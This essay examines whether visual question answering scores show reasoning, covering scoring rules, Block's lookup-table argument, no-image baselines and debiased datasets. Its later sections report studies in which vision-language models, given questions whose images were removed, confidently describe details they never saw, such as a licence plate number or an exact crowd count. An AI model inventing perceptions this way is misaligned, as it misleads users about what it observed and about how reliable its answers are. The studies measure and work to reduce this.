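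Overall, exact matching scores answers too low much more often than too high. In 16.3% of cases, at least four of the five people accepted an answer that VQA accuracy scored 0.3 or 0. The opposite error, a high score for an answer that people rejected, occurred in 1.7% of cases. Mañas and colleagues sorted 400 of the accepted but low-scoring answers by hand. About 34% involved questions with several good answers, 28% involved too much or too little detail, and 21% involved synonyms. In about 8%, the human raters had made the mistake.

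The judges in this study date from 2023 or earlier, and language models have improved a lot since, so a judge built today would probably do better. It's hard to say how much better, because the human raters didn't agree very well with one another either. Their agreement was 62 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 100 is perfect.

A language-model judge can also make the score less reliable. Exact matching always gives the same reply the same score, but LAVE's scores depend on the judge and the prompt. In a preliminary test, cutting the worked examples from eight to one lowered the Flan-T5 version's correlation with human judgments from 66.7 to 59.1. "LLM-judged" scores from two laboratories may therefore not be comparable. The choice between LAVE and VQA accuracy may matter less for ranking systems. On OK-VQA, both put the four systems in the same order, although LAVE brought the top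 two closer together.

### Models that outscore people

In 2021, people still clearly outscored models on VQA v2. *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* (Sheng, Singh and colleagues, 2021) reported a human score of 80.78% on one of the benchmark's test sets, compared with 73.57% for the best model it evaluated there. The survey *From Image to Language* (2023) put the best models at around 84%. *Mind the Uncertainty in Human Disagreement* (Lan, Frassinelli and Plank, 2024) gives 84.03% for one of them, BEiT-3, and Google's fine-tuned Gemma 3 models later reached about the same level. Models now exceed the human figure on that test set, but Sheng and colleagues also reported a human score of 84.73% on a set of validation questions, which would make it roughly a tie.

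As the question about cutting vegetables showed, a system can beat the human score by choosing the most popular wording. Gurari and Grauman's counts for the original photographs allow a rough estimate of how far it can do so. Nine or more people gave the same answer to 51.6% of the questions, and at least three did for about 95%. A system that always gave the most common answer would therefore score at least 93%, about ten points above the 83.30% that people scored. A model that scores in the mid-80s predicts what annotators type better than the average annotator does, but it may still see and understand less than any of them.

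Sheng and colleagues have some direct evidence of such a gap, though only for the models of 2021. They asked crowd workers to write questions that would fool the model that won the 2020 VQA challenge, which took about five tries per successful question on average. This produced 28,522 questions, split into validation and test sets. On the test set, people scored 91.18%, while no model scored above 34%. Low scores are partly to be expected, because the questions were selected for a model's failure on them. But the other models did almost as badly, and the questions were evidently not hard for people, who agreed on them more than on the original ones.

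Matching the most common answer is also a poor measure of how well a model reflects the range of human answers. Lan and colleagues compared BEiT-3 with LXMERT, an older model, on VQA v2 questions that had divided the annotators. BEiT-3 was 17 points more accurate (84.2% against 67.1%), but its probabilities were hardly any closer to the human distribution. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), its distance from that distribution was 0.436 and LXMERT's was 0.448. The exact distances deserve some caution, because Lan and colleagues weighted each distinct answer by how confident the annotators who gave it said they were, not by how many gave it, and they tested the two models on different sets of questions.

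The human figure also depends on how people do the task. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, gave people 960 questions from ten newer benchmarks, with two answer options each, under four viewing conditions. People who read the question first and looked at the image for as long as they liked got 81.0% right. Those who saw the image for 80 milliseconds and then read the question got 66.9%. Of 20 models, 13 beat the people who had 80 milliseconds, but only 6 beat those who had unlimited time. These aren't VQA v2 questions, but the human figures for VQA v2 come from online workers under uncontrolled viewing conditions, so a model's lead of three or four points over them doesn't mean much.

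### What fairer scoring leaves out

WUPS, MaSSeS and LAVE change how a grader compares the reply with the stored answers, but they give the grader no other information. LAVE's rationale explains the judge's mark, not how the system reached its answer. Suppose one system notices snow on the ground in the picture of people in hats, and another has only learned that hats go with warmth. Both might reply "to keep warm", and even a perfect judge of answers would have to give them the same mark.

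## The argument that a right answer does not show reasoning

Whether a VQA score measures reasoning is a question of validity, the degree to which a score supports the conclusion someone draws from it. The idea comes from educational and psychological testing, where the main reference work is *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, produced jointly by the American Educational Research Association and other bodies. It defines validity as a property of each interpretation of a test's scores, not of the test itself, so each interpretation needs its own evidence. A VQA score could be excellent evidence of how well a system predicts what ten online workers will type but poor evidence of how well it reasons.

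A score can be reliable and still carry no information about reasoning. The *Standards* chapter *Reliability/Precision and Errors of Measurement* treats differences between raters, or between versions of a test, as sources of error in a score, and a reliable score has little of this error. A program that ignores both the image and the question and always answers "yes" scores about 71% on the yes/no questions in the 2015 VQA dataset. It would score much the same with ten new annotators per question or with a new batch of similar questions, so the 71% is very reliable.

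Benchmark designers often don't offer evidence of validity. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models. They separated what each benchmark is supposed to measure from the task and the scoring rule. In GSM8K, for instance, the target is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer school word problems, and the rule is exact match. Of the 445 benchmarks, 81.3% used exact matching at least in part and 40.7% used it alone. Only 53.4% of the articles presented evidence of validity, and the reviewers accepted fairly weak evidence, such as designers suggesting that their questions better captured what users want. Pairs of reviewers agreed only moderately on how to classify an article, so the percentages are approximate.

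### The three premises

The argument against reading a VQA score as a measure of reasoning goes like this:

1. A system's score depends only on its answer strings and the answer key.
2. Different processes can produce the same answer string, including processes without the reasoning that the designers wanted to test.
3. On VQA benchmarks, processes without that reasoning often produce the right string.

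Therefore, nobody can tell from the score alone how much reasoning took place.

The premise that short-answer scoring checks only the final answer is true by definition. It also holds for AI judges that grade only the final answer. The argument does not apply to benchmarks that also grade the written reasoning.

A right answer is evidence of reasoning to the extent that it is more likely with reasoning than without it. The argument therefore depends on how often other processes produce right answers, not just on whether they can. Someone could pass a hundred-question exam by luck, but the chance is so small that examiners ignore it.

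Suppose reasoning answers a yes/no question correctly 95% of the time and a shortcut does so 78% of the time. If someone initially thinks a model is equally likely to be using either, a right answer should raise their probability that it reasoned from 50% to about 55% (0.95 / (0.95 + 0.78)). If the shortcut worked only 5% of the time, a right answer would raise that probability to 95%.

Examples are enough to show that different processes can give the same answer. The premise about frequency needs evidence, most of which comes from experiments in which researchers remove the image, ask the model related questions or check its written steps.

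### A machine that looks up its answers

The best-known example is a thought experiment in the philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), which argues against the view that intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks. That view grew out of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

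Block pointed out that people can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. He imagined a large team of programmers writing out every such conversation in which one party's remarks are sensible, and storing them in a machine. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. When the judge replies, the machine keeps only the conversations that begin with the three sentences typed so far, and continues in the same way. The machine would answer sensibly whatever the judge typed, but Block concluded that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers.

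Nobody could build this machine, because by Block's rough estimate it would need to store about 10^1500 conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replied that he was refuting a claim about what intelligence *is*, and that a merely possible counterexample is enough for that.

A lookup table for a VQA benchmark is easier to build, because it needs answers only to the questions in the benchmark. The 2015 dataset has about 760,000 questions, and a table with one row for each would fit on a phone. A system with this table could get the highest possible score without recognising a single object. Block extended his argument to sight by imagining Martians whose eyes send grids of black and white dots to the brain. The number of possible grids is finite, so programmers could in principle list them all, and a digital photograph is the same sort of grid with more colours.

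Benchmark designers try to prevent this by withholding the answers to the test questions, but a system can still look up similar questions. For each new question and image, one baseline that Agrawal and colleagues tested found the closest matches in the training data and gave their most common answer. This method, which crudely resembles Block's machine, scored 71.89% on yes/no questions and 42.70% overall, about three quarters of the 57.75% overall that their best model scored.

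Selvaraju and colleagues describe an ordinary trained model that correctly answered "yes" to "Is the banana ripe enough to eat?" but then answered "green" to "Are the bananas mostly green or yellow?", although they were yellow. A person would normally judge ripeness by colour, and someone who thought the bananas were green would probably say "no". The model seems to have reached "yes" some other way, perhaps because "yes" is the more common answer to such questions.

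One inconsistent pair of answers doesn't prove this. The model may have misread the question about colour, or judged ripeness from something else, such as brown spots. Judging from spots would be good reasoning, even if the question's author didn't have it in mind. Block similarly thinks it would be chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent if they behaved as we do but processed information very differently. His argument rules out certain ways of producing an answer but doesn't require any particular one. "The intended reasoning" should likewise include any process in which the answer depends on the relevant facts in the picture.

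### How much reasoning a score implies

A simple model puts numbers on the problem. Suppose a system reasons out a share r of the questions and gets all of them right. It guesses on the rest, where "guessing" covers any shortcut, and succeeds at a rate g. Its accuracy A is then

A = r + (1 − r)g

and solving for r gives

r = (A − g) / (1 − g).

The best model in the 2015 study scored 80.50% on yes/no questions. Agrawal and colleagues also tested several methods that don't do the intended reasoning, and the table uses those methods' scores as values for g. The question-only model is the 80.50% model without its image half. The last column assumes that reasoning succeeds 95.77% of the time, the human agreement score on yes/no questions, rather than always, so r = (A − g) / (0.9577 − g).

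| If guessing works as well as... | g | r if reasoning always succeeds | r if reasoning scores 95.77% |
|---|---|---|---|
| being right half the time | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| always answering "yes" | 0.7081 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| copying from similar questions | 0.7189 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| the question-only model | 0.7841 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

A score of 80.50% is compatible with a system that reasons out about 60% of the questions or one that reasons out 10%. The figure of 0.61 for r, the share of questions reasoned out, is almost certainly too high, because a coin toss scores more than half under the ten-annotator rule. When annotators disagree, both answers earn credit. All ten people gave the same answer to only 54% of the yes/no questions. On the others, if everybody answered "yes" or "no", the credit for the two answers adds up to at least 1.3. A coin toss would therefore average at least 57%, which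 makes r at most 0.55.

The model also assumes that the system either reasons or guesses on each question, whereas a real system might do both. For instance, it might favor "yes" because of the question's wording and answer "no" only if the picture clearly shows otherwise.

A more doubtful assumption is that guessing works as well on the questions the system doesn't answer by reasoning as on the whole set. If the system reasons mainly where shortcuts fail, the remaining questions are easier to guess and r is lower than the table shows, while r is higher if the system reasons mainly where a shortcut would have worked. Without any assumption about g, the formula allows every value of r from 0 to 0.805.

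Finally, r reflects object recognition as well as reasoning, because many yes/no questions ask only whether something is in the picture. The share of questions that the system answered by combining visual information with knowledge or inference could be much smaller than r.

A high score can still be informative under the formula. If a system scored 95% and shortcuts still worked only 78.41% of the time, r would be 0.77. But g depends on the system as well as the questions. A newer model was trained on far more text than the 2015 question-only model and probably guesses better, so researchers have to measure g again for each system. One way to estimate it is to test the system without the image.

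### Credit without reasoning, and reasoning without credit

Short-answer scoring can give full credit to an answer reached by bad reasoning or no reasoning, as apparently happened with the bananas. It can also give no credit to good reasoning that ends in an unexpected answer. For example, "it is cold outside" scored zero as an explanation of why people are wearing hats. This second error is especially common on "why" questions.

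Correct guesses raise the score and rejected wordings lower it, so the two errors can partly cancel out in the average and still mislead anyone comparing two systems. On a test of 100 questions, one system might reason out 80 answers, lose credit on 15 of them because of its wording, and guess 10 of the other 20 correctly. Another might reason out only 40, always in the annotators' words, and guess 35 of the other 60 correctly. Both would score 75, although the first system reasoned out twice as many answers.

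Better string comparison can only keep good answers from losing credit. It may even give more credit to guesses, because a lenient judge accepts more of those too.

Comparing scores with human judgments of answers can underestimate how often a system gets credit without reasoning. Mañas and colleagues found that exact matching rarely gives a high score to an answer that people reject, but the people in that study were judging answers, not the reasoning behind them. A lucky "yes" to the question about the ripe banana would count as a proper success, because "yes" is the correct answer.

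### Exams for people

Schools also mark answers, often on multiple-choice tests, and most people accept that a student who does well in a mathematics exam can reason mathematically. Demanding more evidence of reasoning from a machine could look like a double standard.

Exam marks are evidence of reasoning in people, but examiners who draw that conclusion rely on knowing roughly how students work and which tricks they can use. An ordinary student hasn't studied hundreds of thousands of answered questions by the people who wrote the exam. The 2015 models were trained on that many, written by the same workers, under the same instructions, as the test questions. An examiner would also trust a high mark less from a student who had memorised a huge stock of past papers, so the standard is the same for people and machines.

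Testing specialists don't assume that correct answers show reasoning, even when people take the test. *Evidence based on Response Processes*, a slide from the US National Assessment Governing Board (NAGB), gives the example of a test said to measure higher-level thinking. To support that claim, the developers would have to show that test takers aren't just recalling something from memory. The slide's methods include asking people to think aloud or show their work. *Development and Validation of a Physics Problem-Solving Assessment Rubric*, a dissertation on physics teaching, criticizes most classroom tests for focusing on whether results are correct, which doesn't adequately describe students' skills. The comparison with exams therefore mostly supports the argument that a right answer in VQA does not show reasoning.

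### Reasoning as a pattern of right answers

A more philosophical reply is that reasoning is just getting things right across a wide enough range of cases. We can't look inside other people's heads, and we credit them with reasoning because of what they say and do. If a system answers every sort of question correctly, asking whether it really reasoned seems pointless.

Block answers the charge that he is simply redefining "intelligence" with the example of Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones goes second against one and first against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board. We would stop calling him a genius as soon as we learned how he did it. Block takes this to show that, even under our ordinary concept of intelligence, a performance can mislead us when it merely echoes someone else's intelligence. A system that has learned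 which answers annotators usually give, and repeats them without using the picture, echoes their intelligence in much the same way.

Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and Psychologism*, disputes Block's argument, holding that the machine's linguistic behaviour disqualifies it, not the nature of its inner processes. The disagreement matters for the theory of mind, but much less for VQA. The view that Block attacked concerns sensible replies to *anything* the judge might type, while a VQA score covers a fixed set of questions, about three on each photograph, which need not be related. Someone who thinks that reasoning is just a pattern of behaviour should still want to know what the system says about the colour of the bananas, and would count "green" against it. A broad and connected pattern of answers can be strong evidence of reasoning, but a short-answer score summarises a much narrower pattern.

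Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, looked for a broader pattern across 53 models and 56 benchmarks. They labelled each benchmark with the ability or safety property it is supposed to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge or bias. Then they ranked the models on every benchmark and calculated how closely the rankings matched. If reasoning benchmarks measure something distinctive, their rankings should resemble each other more than they resemble those from, say, knowledge benchmarks.

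Across the 17 capability benchmarks, model rankings often matched about as well between benchmarks with different labels as between benchmarks with the same label. In some cases, benchmarks with similar designs, such as the same answer format, matched better than benchmarks that were supposed to measure the same thing. Accuracy on BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, followed the reasoning benchmarks more closely than it followed other bias benchmarks.

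Models with more knowledge usually reason better too, which could explain part of the match in rankings even if every benchmark measured exactly what it is labeled as measuring. The labels are also broad. Still, the result means that a high rank on a "reasoning" benchmark is weak evidence of reasoning in particular, rather than of general ability. Desai and colleagues drew many of their benchmarks from a large study of language models, so the result applies to questions about images only by analogy.

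### Harder questions

If shortcuts are the problem, designers could write questions that shortcuts can't answer. The formula supports this idea. When g is 0.1, a system that scores 60% must have reasoned out about 56% of the questions, so its score is close to r. When g is 0.5, the same score implies that the system reasoned out only 20% of them.

This argument depends on how hard a question is to guess, which can differ from how hard it is to answer. Counting the objects in a crowded photograph can be difficult, but the answer is usually a small number. On the original photographs, "2" made up 26.04% of the answers to number questions. The question about what the mustache is made of is easy for anyone who sees the picture but nearly impossible to guess without it.

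Dataset designers have also found shortcuts hard to remove. *Robust Visual Question Answering* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) surveys the attempts. The original VQA dataset had strong language priors ("tennis" was the right answer to 41% of questions starting with "what sport is"), so VQA v2 added, for almost every question, a similar picture with a different answer. The answers in its training and test sets still followed similar patterns. Later datasets deliberately changed those patterns, but other researchers then found shortcuts that combine the wording with the image. For example, a system could learn that when a question contains "doing" and the picture contains a man, a hand and a surfboard, one particular answer is usually right. In VQA-CE, a dataset built to expose this kind of rule, 90% of the shortcuts were combinations of words and objects. Testing a system without the image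 wouldn't reveal these shortcuts, because the system does use the image, though only as a list of objects.

Harder benchmarks also don't stay hard. Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj give the example of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of text problems that was once a leading test of reasoning. GPT-4o reached 90.0% on it, and a successor called BIG-Bench Extra Hard followed. They see such cycles as a sign that developers optimise for the test, but scores would also rise if models were getting better at reasoning, and we can't tell which is happening from the scores alone. They also note that many newer multimodal benchmarks take questions from exams, textbooks and web pages, while models learn from vast amounts of web data that outsiders can't inspect. A model may have seen a very difficult question together with its answer, and then it can repeat the stored answer, as Block's machine does.

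Harder questions are still useful because they make many shortcuts less successful. A benchmark with a measured, low guessing rate supports much stronger conclusions than one without, but difficulty alone doesn't establish that rate.

### When only the answer matters

Many users don't care how a system reaches its answers. The testing profession's *Standards* don't always require evidence of how people solve a problem, because some tests are only meant to show whether they solved it. Someone who wants to sort holiday photographs can choose a system by its accuracy alone, provided that the photographs and questions resemble those in the test.

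The proviso matters because shortcuts depend on the patterns in a particular dataset. A blind person might use a phone to ask whether some bananas are ripe. A system that nearly always says "yes" could be right most of the time, but it would be useless to someone trying to tell ripe bananas from unripe ones. Its average accuracy doesn't show this problem, because its mistakes all fall on the unripe bananas.

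*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were capabilities, treating a good score on mathematics problems as an ability to reason mathematically. The score is enough for a user who needs only correct answers, but that doesn't justify the claim about reasoning.

### Models may be reasoning anyway

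The argument leaves open whether models reason, because a system that worked through every question as the designers hoped could get the same score as one with a large enough table of answers. The formula doesn't rule out that even the 2015 model reasoned out most of the yes/no questions. A low score doesn't show that a system failed to reason, because the system may reason well but word its answers badly.

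Someone can distrust the benchmarks and still think that models do more than copy patterns. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) takes this position on language models, rejecting the idea that they only stitch together likely sequences of words. The researchers gave models tasks in small invented languages. Models that do well on standard tests had difficulty with them, including the base version of Llama-3-70B, which had scored 81.3% on BIG-Bench Hard. The researchers thought the most plausible explanation was that at least some of the standard benchmarks don't measure what they are supposed to. But they also took the results on their own tasks as evidence that the models form abstractions based on meaning. Since the tasks contained no images, the results support a similar conclusion about vision-language models only indirectly.

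## Right answers without the image

A language prior is a regularity that lets someone guess an answer from the wording of the question. "What color is the banana?" has a strong one, since most bananas in photographs are yellow. To measure how often such guesses are right, researchers run a no-image baseline, in which they give a system the questions without the images and score its answers as usual. This is the simplest way to estimate g, the guessing rate in the formula for how much reasoning a score implies.

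### People and machines without pictures

Agrawal and colleagues ran this baseline for their 2015 dataset, on people as well as on models.

| Who answers, and from what | All | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, question only | 40.81% | 67.60% | 25.77% | 21.22% |
| Model, question only | 50.39% | 78.41% | 34.68% | 30.03% |
| Best model, question and image | 57.75% | 80.50% | 36.77% | 43.08% |
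| People, question and image | 83.30% | 95.77% | 83.39% | 72.67% |

Seeing the image raised people's scores by more than 42 points and the model's by about 7. On yes/no and number questions the model gained only about 2 points. A simpler model did much better with the image on "what sport" questions (81.12%, up from 37.96%) but slightly worse on "how many" questions (40.33%, down from 43.78%). Its image features described the scene as a whole, which helps with recognising a tennis match but not with counting.

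A model without the picture beat people without the picture by almost ten points because it had trained on hundreds of thousands of the dataset's questions and answers and had learned the annotators' habits. The people had common sense, but they didn't know what the other questions and answers looked like. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2017) counted some of these habits in *Making the V in VQA Matter*. "2" is the right answer to 39% of the questions that start with "How many". Workers wrote their questions while looking at the picture, so they tended to ask about things that were in it. Questions that start with "Is there a clock" have the answer "yes" 98% of the time. A program that says "yes" to every question starting with "Do you see a", without reading the rest, scores 87%.

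People who answered without seeing the images scored 67.60% on yes/no questions, below the 70.81% that a program gets by always answering "yes". They evidently didn't allow for how often the answer is "yes". Some of the model's lead over them probably also comes from wording, since it had learned how annotators phrase their answers.

Knowing the colour of bananas helps anywhere, because it is a fact about the world. But these workers tended to ask about clocks only when the picture contained one, and a system that relies on that habit would lose the benefit with users who can't see the picture, such as the blind people the task was partly meant for.

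### Repairing the datasets

Goyal and colleagues built VQA v2 so that answering its questions would require the image. For each question, a worker saw the answer and the 24 images most similar to the original, and picked one where the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten new workers then answered the question for the new image. The dataset has about 1.1 million image-question pairs.

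A question-only system must give the same answer for both pictures in a pair, so it can be right about at most one of them. If every question had a perfect pair and annotators always agreed, no such system could score above 50%. The real dataset doesn't meet these conditions. For 22% of the questions, workers found no suitable picture among the 24, for instance when they needed a banana that wasn't yellow. For about 9%, the new annotators' most common answer was the same as the old one. The question-only model still scored 67.95% on yes/no questions.

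A model that can use the image also showed signs of guessing. Trained on the original dataset, it gave the same answer to both pictures in 59.9% of pairs and got both right in 13.5%. Trained on the paired data, it gave the same answer in 49.4% and got both right in 17.7%.

The training and test answers were still similar after pairing, which Ma and colleagues trace partly to how the underlying photographs were split, so a system could still use any prior left in the training answers to score well on the test. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, removed this advantage with VQA-CP, short for "Visual Question Answering under Changing Priors". They pooled the training and validation questions, grouped them by their opening words and their answer, and put each whole group into either the new training set or the new test set. In the first version, for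 example, the most common answer to "what sport" questions is "tennis" in the training set and "skiing" in the test set. Both sets contain the same kind of pictures, so the change should hardly affect a system that bases its answers on the image.

The next table compares a question-only model with MCB, the model that won the 2016 VQA challenge. For each dataset, both models were trained on that dataset's training set.

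| Dataset | Question only | MCB, with the image | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA (2015) | 48.23% | 60.97% | 12.74 |
| VQA v2 | 43.01% | 59.71% | 16.70 |
| VQA-CP v1 | 20.16% | 34.39% | 14.23 |
| VQA-CP v2 | 15.95% | 36.33% | 20.38 |

MCB lost more than 23 percentage points when the answer priors of VQA v2 changed. On yes/no questions it fell from 77.91% to 41.01%, which is below chance, so it was often following the training pattern against what the picture showed. But its lead over the question-only model didn't shrink, so it was using the image about as much as before and had lost the points it used to get from priors. Changing the priors also reversed the order of two other models, so the original scores were a doubtful guide even to which system was better.

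Hudson and Manning objected that tests like VQA-CP penalize models, "maybe unjustly", for learning real features of their training data. They argued that an educated guess is legitimate, for people and machines alike, when no other information is available. This is partly right. Someone who assumes that the banana in a blurred photograph is yellow is reasoning well, and a test that reverses the usual pattern makes this look like a mistake. A VQA-CP score is therefore a poor estimate of how a system would do in ordinary use. But the test does supply other information, because it includes the picture. Even a legitimate guess is no evidence that the system looked at the picture, and the original scores are misleading because such guesses are treated as evidence that it did.

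Their own remedy in GQA was to weaken the priors without reversing them. Because a program generates the questions, it can also sort them into groups, such as questions about the colour of apples. Within each group, it discards questions with common answers, which flattens the distribution but keeps the answers in the same order of frequency. Red apples might still outnumber green ones, but by less. This step, together with some filtering, cut 22 million questions to 1.7 million. A question-only model scored 41.07%, the best model with images 54.06% and people 89.3%. On open questions, where the answer isn't one of two options, the question-only model scored 22.69% and the best model 38.91%.

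The overall gap of 13 points is no larger than on the original VQA dataset. GQA made guessing less effective on open questions, but the models of 2019 had few other ways to answer.

### Frontier models without images

In the 2010s, question-only models used the benchmark's own training set to learn which answers were likely. Developers of current models often don't train them on the benchmark, or don't do so knowingly, which might reduce this problem. But current models also bring far more knowledge to the questions.

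Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, tested this on four leading models of 2025: GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They used six benchmarks, three general and three medical, and removed the images or video frames while leaving the instructions unchanged. The prompt still told the model to answer on the basis of the image, and nothing in it admitted that the image was missing. They then calculated what they call the mirage score:

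mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy without the image. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks at the high end.

On a separate set of 200 questions that ask about an image but come without one, the models described visual details with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time on average. Asadi and colleagues call such a description a mirage. For example, Gemini-3-Pro gave a licence plate number and reported exactly 98 people in a crowd. Telling the models to base their statements on the visual evidence, as benchmark prompts commonly do, raised the rate to 90–100% for most models.

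For three of the models and three of the benchmarks, Asadi and colleagues published the number of questions answered correctly without images. GPT-5.1 got 829 of the 1,730 questions in MMMU-Pro right, or 47.9%. With images it scored 76.0%, so it kept 0.479/0.760, or 63%, of its accuracy. The same calculation for the others gives:

| Model | MMMU-Pro | MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | MicroVQA (microscopy) |
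|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 63% | 67% | 71% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 73% | 75% | 71% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 55% | 49% | 47% |

Most of these ratios are below the 70–80% average, so the three benchmarks missing from the table must have pulled it up. The counts also conflict with one of the paper's main claims, that for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the gain from adding them. Gemini-3-Pro got 32.1% on MicroVQA without images and 68.8% with them, a gain of 36.7 points, and its gain on MedXpertQA-MM was also larger than its accuracy without images. The counts and the claim may be based on different runs.

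Lucky guesses also inflate the ratio of accuracy without images to accuracy with them. The tested version of the medical benchmark VQA-RAD consists of yes/no questions, so if a model scored 70% with images, random guessing would be expected to match 71% of that accuracy. MicroVQA has five options per question, so random guessing gets 20%. Subtracting that from both of GPT-5.1's scores lowers its ratio on MicroVQA from 71% to 57%, which is still high for a benchmark about microscope images. MMMU-Pro is a more striking case because its designers had already filtered out questions that text-only models could solve.

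Asadi and colleagues also trained a text-only language model on a benchmark's own questions, much as researchers did in 2015. They trained the model, which has 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large multiple-choice benchmark about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On a held-out test set, it outscored all the frontier models they compared and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The base model came out about nine months before the benchmark, so its original training data is unlikely to have included the answers.

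The comparison is uneven because neither the radiologists nor the frontier models had studied 100,000 of the benchmark's questions. The result shows that patterns in the questions and options are enough to outscore an expert who looks at the X-ray, but not that the frontier models used the same patterns.

### How to ask for a guess

The score without images also depends on the prompt. Asadi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the same questions but told it that the image had been removed and that it should take its best guess. Its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. Across 30 subject categories of MMMU-Pro, it did better without this instruction in 23, worse in 5 and equally well in 2.

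The researchers suggest that the model relies on obvious clues when told to guess, but also uses hidden regularities in the benchmark when it answers as if there were a picture. They acknowledge that this mechanism is an inference. The added sentence could also have lowered the score for more ordinary reasons, such as making the model more hesitant or changing how long it worked on the question. Benchmark designers often tell a model to guess in order to find questions that don't need the image. Whatever the mechanism, this method probably misses some.

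When tested without images, Gemini-3-Pro scored higher if the prompt named the dataset. The name contains no information about microscopy or medicine, so the model's training data probably included the dataset or descriptions of it.

Some benchmarks depend on the image much more than others. *Test-Time Training for Modality Order Consistency in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a fairly small model, scored 26.6% without images on MMStar, where random guessing gets 25%. On AI2D, which asks about science diagrams, it scored 59.3% without images and up to 84.5% with them. *MMGist* (2026) reports text-only accuracies of 66.7% on AI2D and 51.2% on MMMU. It explains that the phrasing or the options sometimes give the answer away, and that other questions ask for a fact that a language model has already learned.

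Without the image, a model can answer correctly by picking the only sensible-looking option, which is a shortcut. It may also answer a physics question from the numbers in the text, in which case it may be reasoning very well, though not about the picture. A no-image baseline shows how much the questions depend on the image, but it can't distinguish these two cases.

Some benchmark designers now routinely report how models score without the image. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), which introduces a benchmark in Polish, tests models without the image and, separately, without the question, leaving only the image and any answer options. The second test detects options that reveal which answer is correct. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) generates questions from images, then removes the images to check that scores fall.

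### Filtering out the questions that models can guess

Asadi and colleagues propose a filter, B-Clean, for existing benchmarks. Every model in a comparison first answers all the questions without images. The researchers then delete each question that at least one model got right and compare the models on the rest with images. With GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro, the filter kept 428 of the 1,730 questions in MMMU-Pro, 514 of 2,000 in MedXpertQA-MM and 240 of 1,042 in MicroVQA.

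The filter deletes many of these questions by chance alone. If three models picked at random among five options, the chance that all three would miss is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, so the filter would delete almost half of a benchmark with no defective questions. The result therefore doesn't show that three quarters of these questions are defective, and Asadi and colleagues don't claim that it does.

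| Model | MMMU-Pro, full → filtered | MedXpertQA-MM, full → filtered | MicroVQA, full → filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 65.5% → 41.1% | 61.5% → 15.4% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 68.0% → 68.2% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 63.5% → 22.1% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 81.0% → 72.8% | 77.8% → 52.3% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from random guessing. On the 240 questions left after filtering, that is 37 right answers instead of 48, and a random guesser would do that badly about one time in twenty. The low score could be bad luck, but the filter is a likelier explanation. A question survives only if all three models get it wrong without the image. Some questions survive because the text gives no help, as intended. Others probably survive because the wording points towards a wrong option, which the model may still choose when it has the image. Questions with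 a mistake in the answer key also tend to survive, since a good model won't match the key.

The filtered score is thus biased in the opposite direction from the original. A model that ignored the images and repeated its earlier answers would score zero, however good those answers were on the full benchmark. B-Clean resembles VQA-CP in this respect, since relying on priors also lowers a model's score there. B-Clean works as a stress test, but neither GPT-5.1's original score of 61.5% nor its filtered score of 15.4% measures how well it understands microscope images.

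Asadi and colleagues present the filtered scores as a relative comparison among the models that took part, and they stress that the order changed on two of the three benchmarks. Both changes involve GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, whose scores are close. After filtering, they are about five questions apart on MMMU-Pro and about ten apart on MedXpertQA-MM, where they were about eight apart before filtering. Another run could easily change the order again.

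### Why models answer anyway

Later studies in 2026 confirmed that the behaviour is common and investigated its causes. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) measured mirage rates of 57.3–75.0% for 14 models on 19,004 samples from ten fields. They also built a detector that uses a separate image-and-text model to check whether the picture fits the question before anyone sees the answer. The detector alone reduced the mirage rate to 7.5%.

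Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the behaviour to the way developers train these models. The standard training loss penalises a model for giving the right answer a low probability. Ahmed and colleagues compare the best possible model that uses the image with the best possible model that ignores it, and show that their losses differ by exactly

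I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V).

Here A is the answer, V the image and Q the question. H(A | Q) is the uncertainty about the answer that remains after reading the question, and H(A | Q, V) is what remains after seeing the image as well. The difference is the information the image adds.

The clock questions from the 2015 dataset show how little a model can gain from using the image. If "yes" is right 98% of the time, the uncertainty left after reading the question is about 0.14 bits, compared with 1 bit for a question with evenly balanced answers. Using the image can reduce the loss by at most 0.14 bits, even if the image always determines the answer. Training therefore does little to make the model use the image. Ordinary training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so training doesn't teach a model how to handle them.

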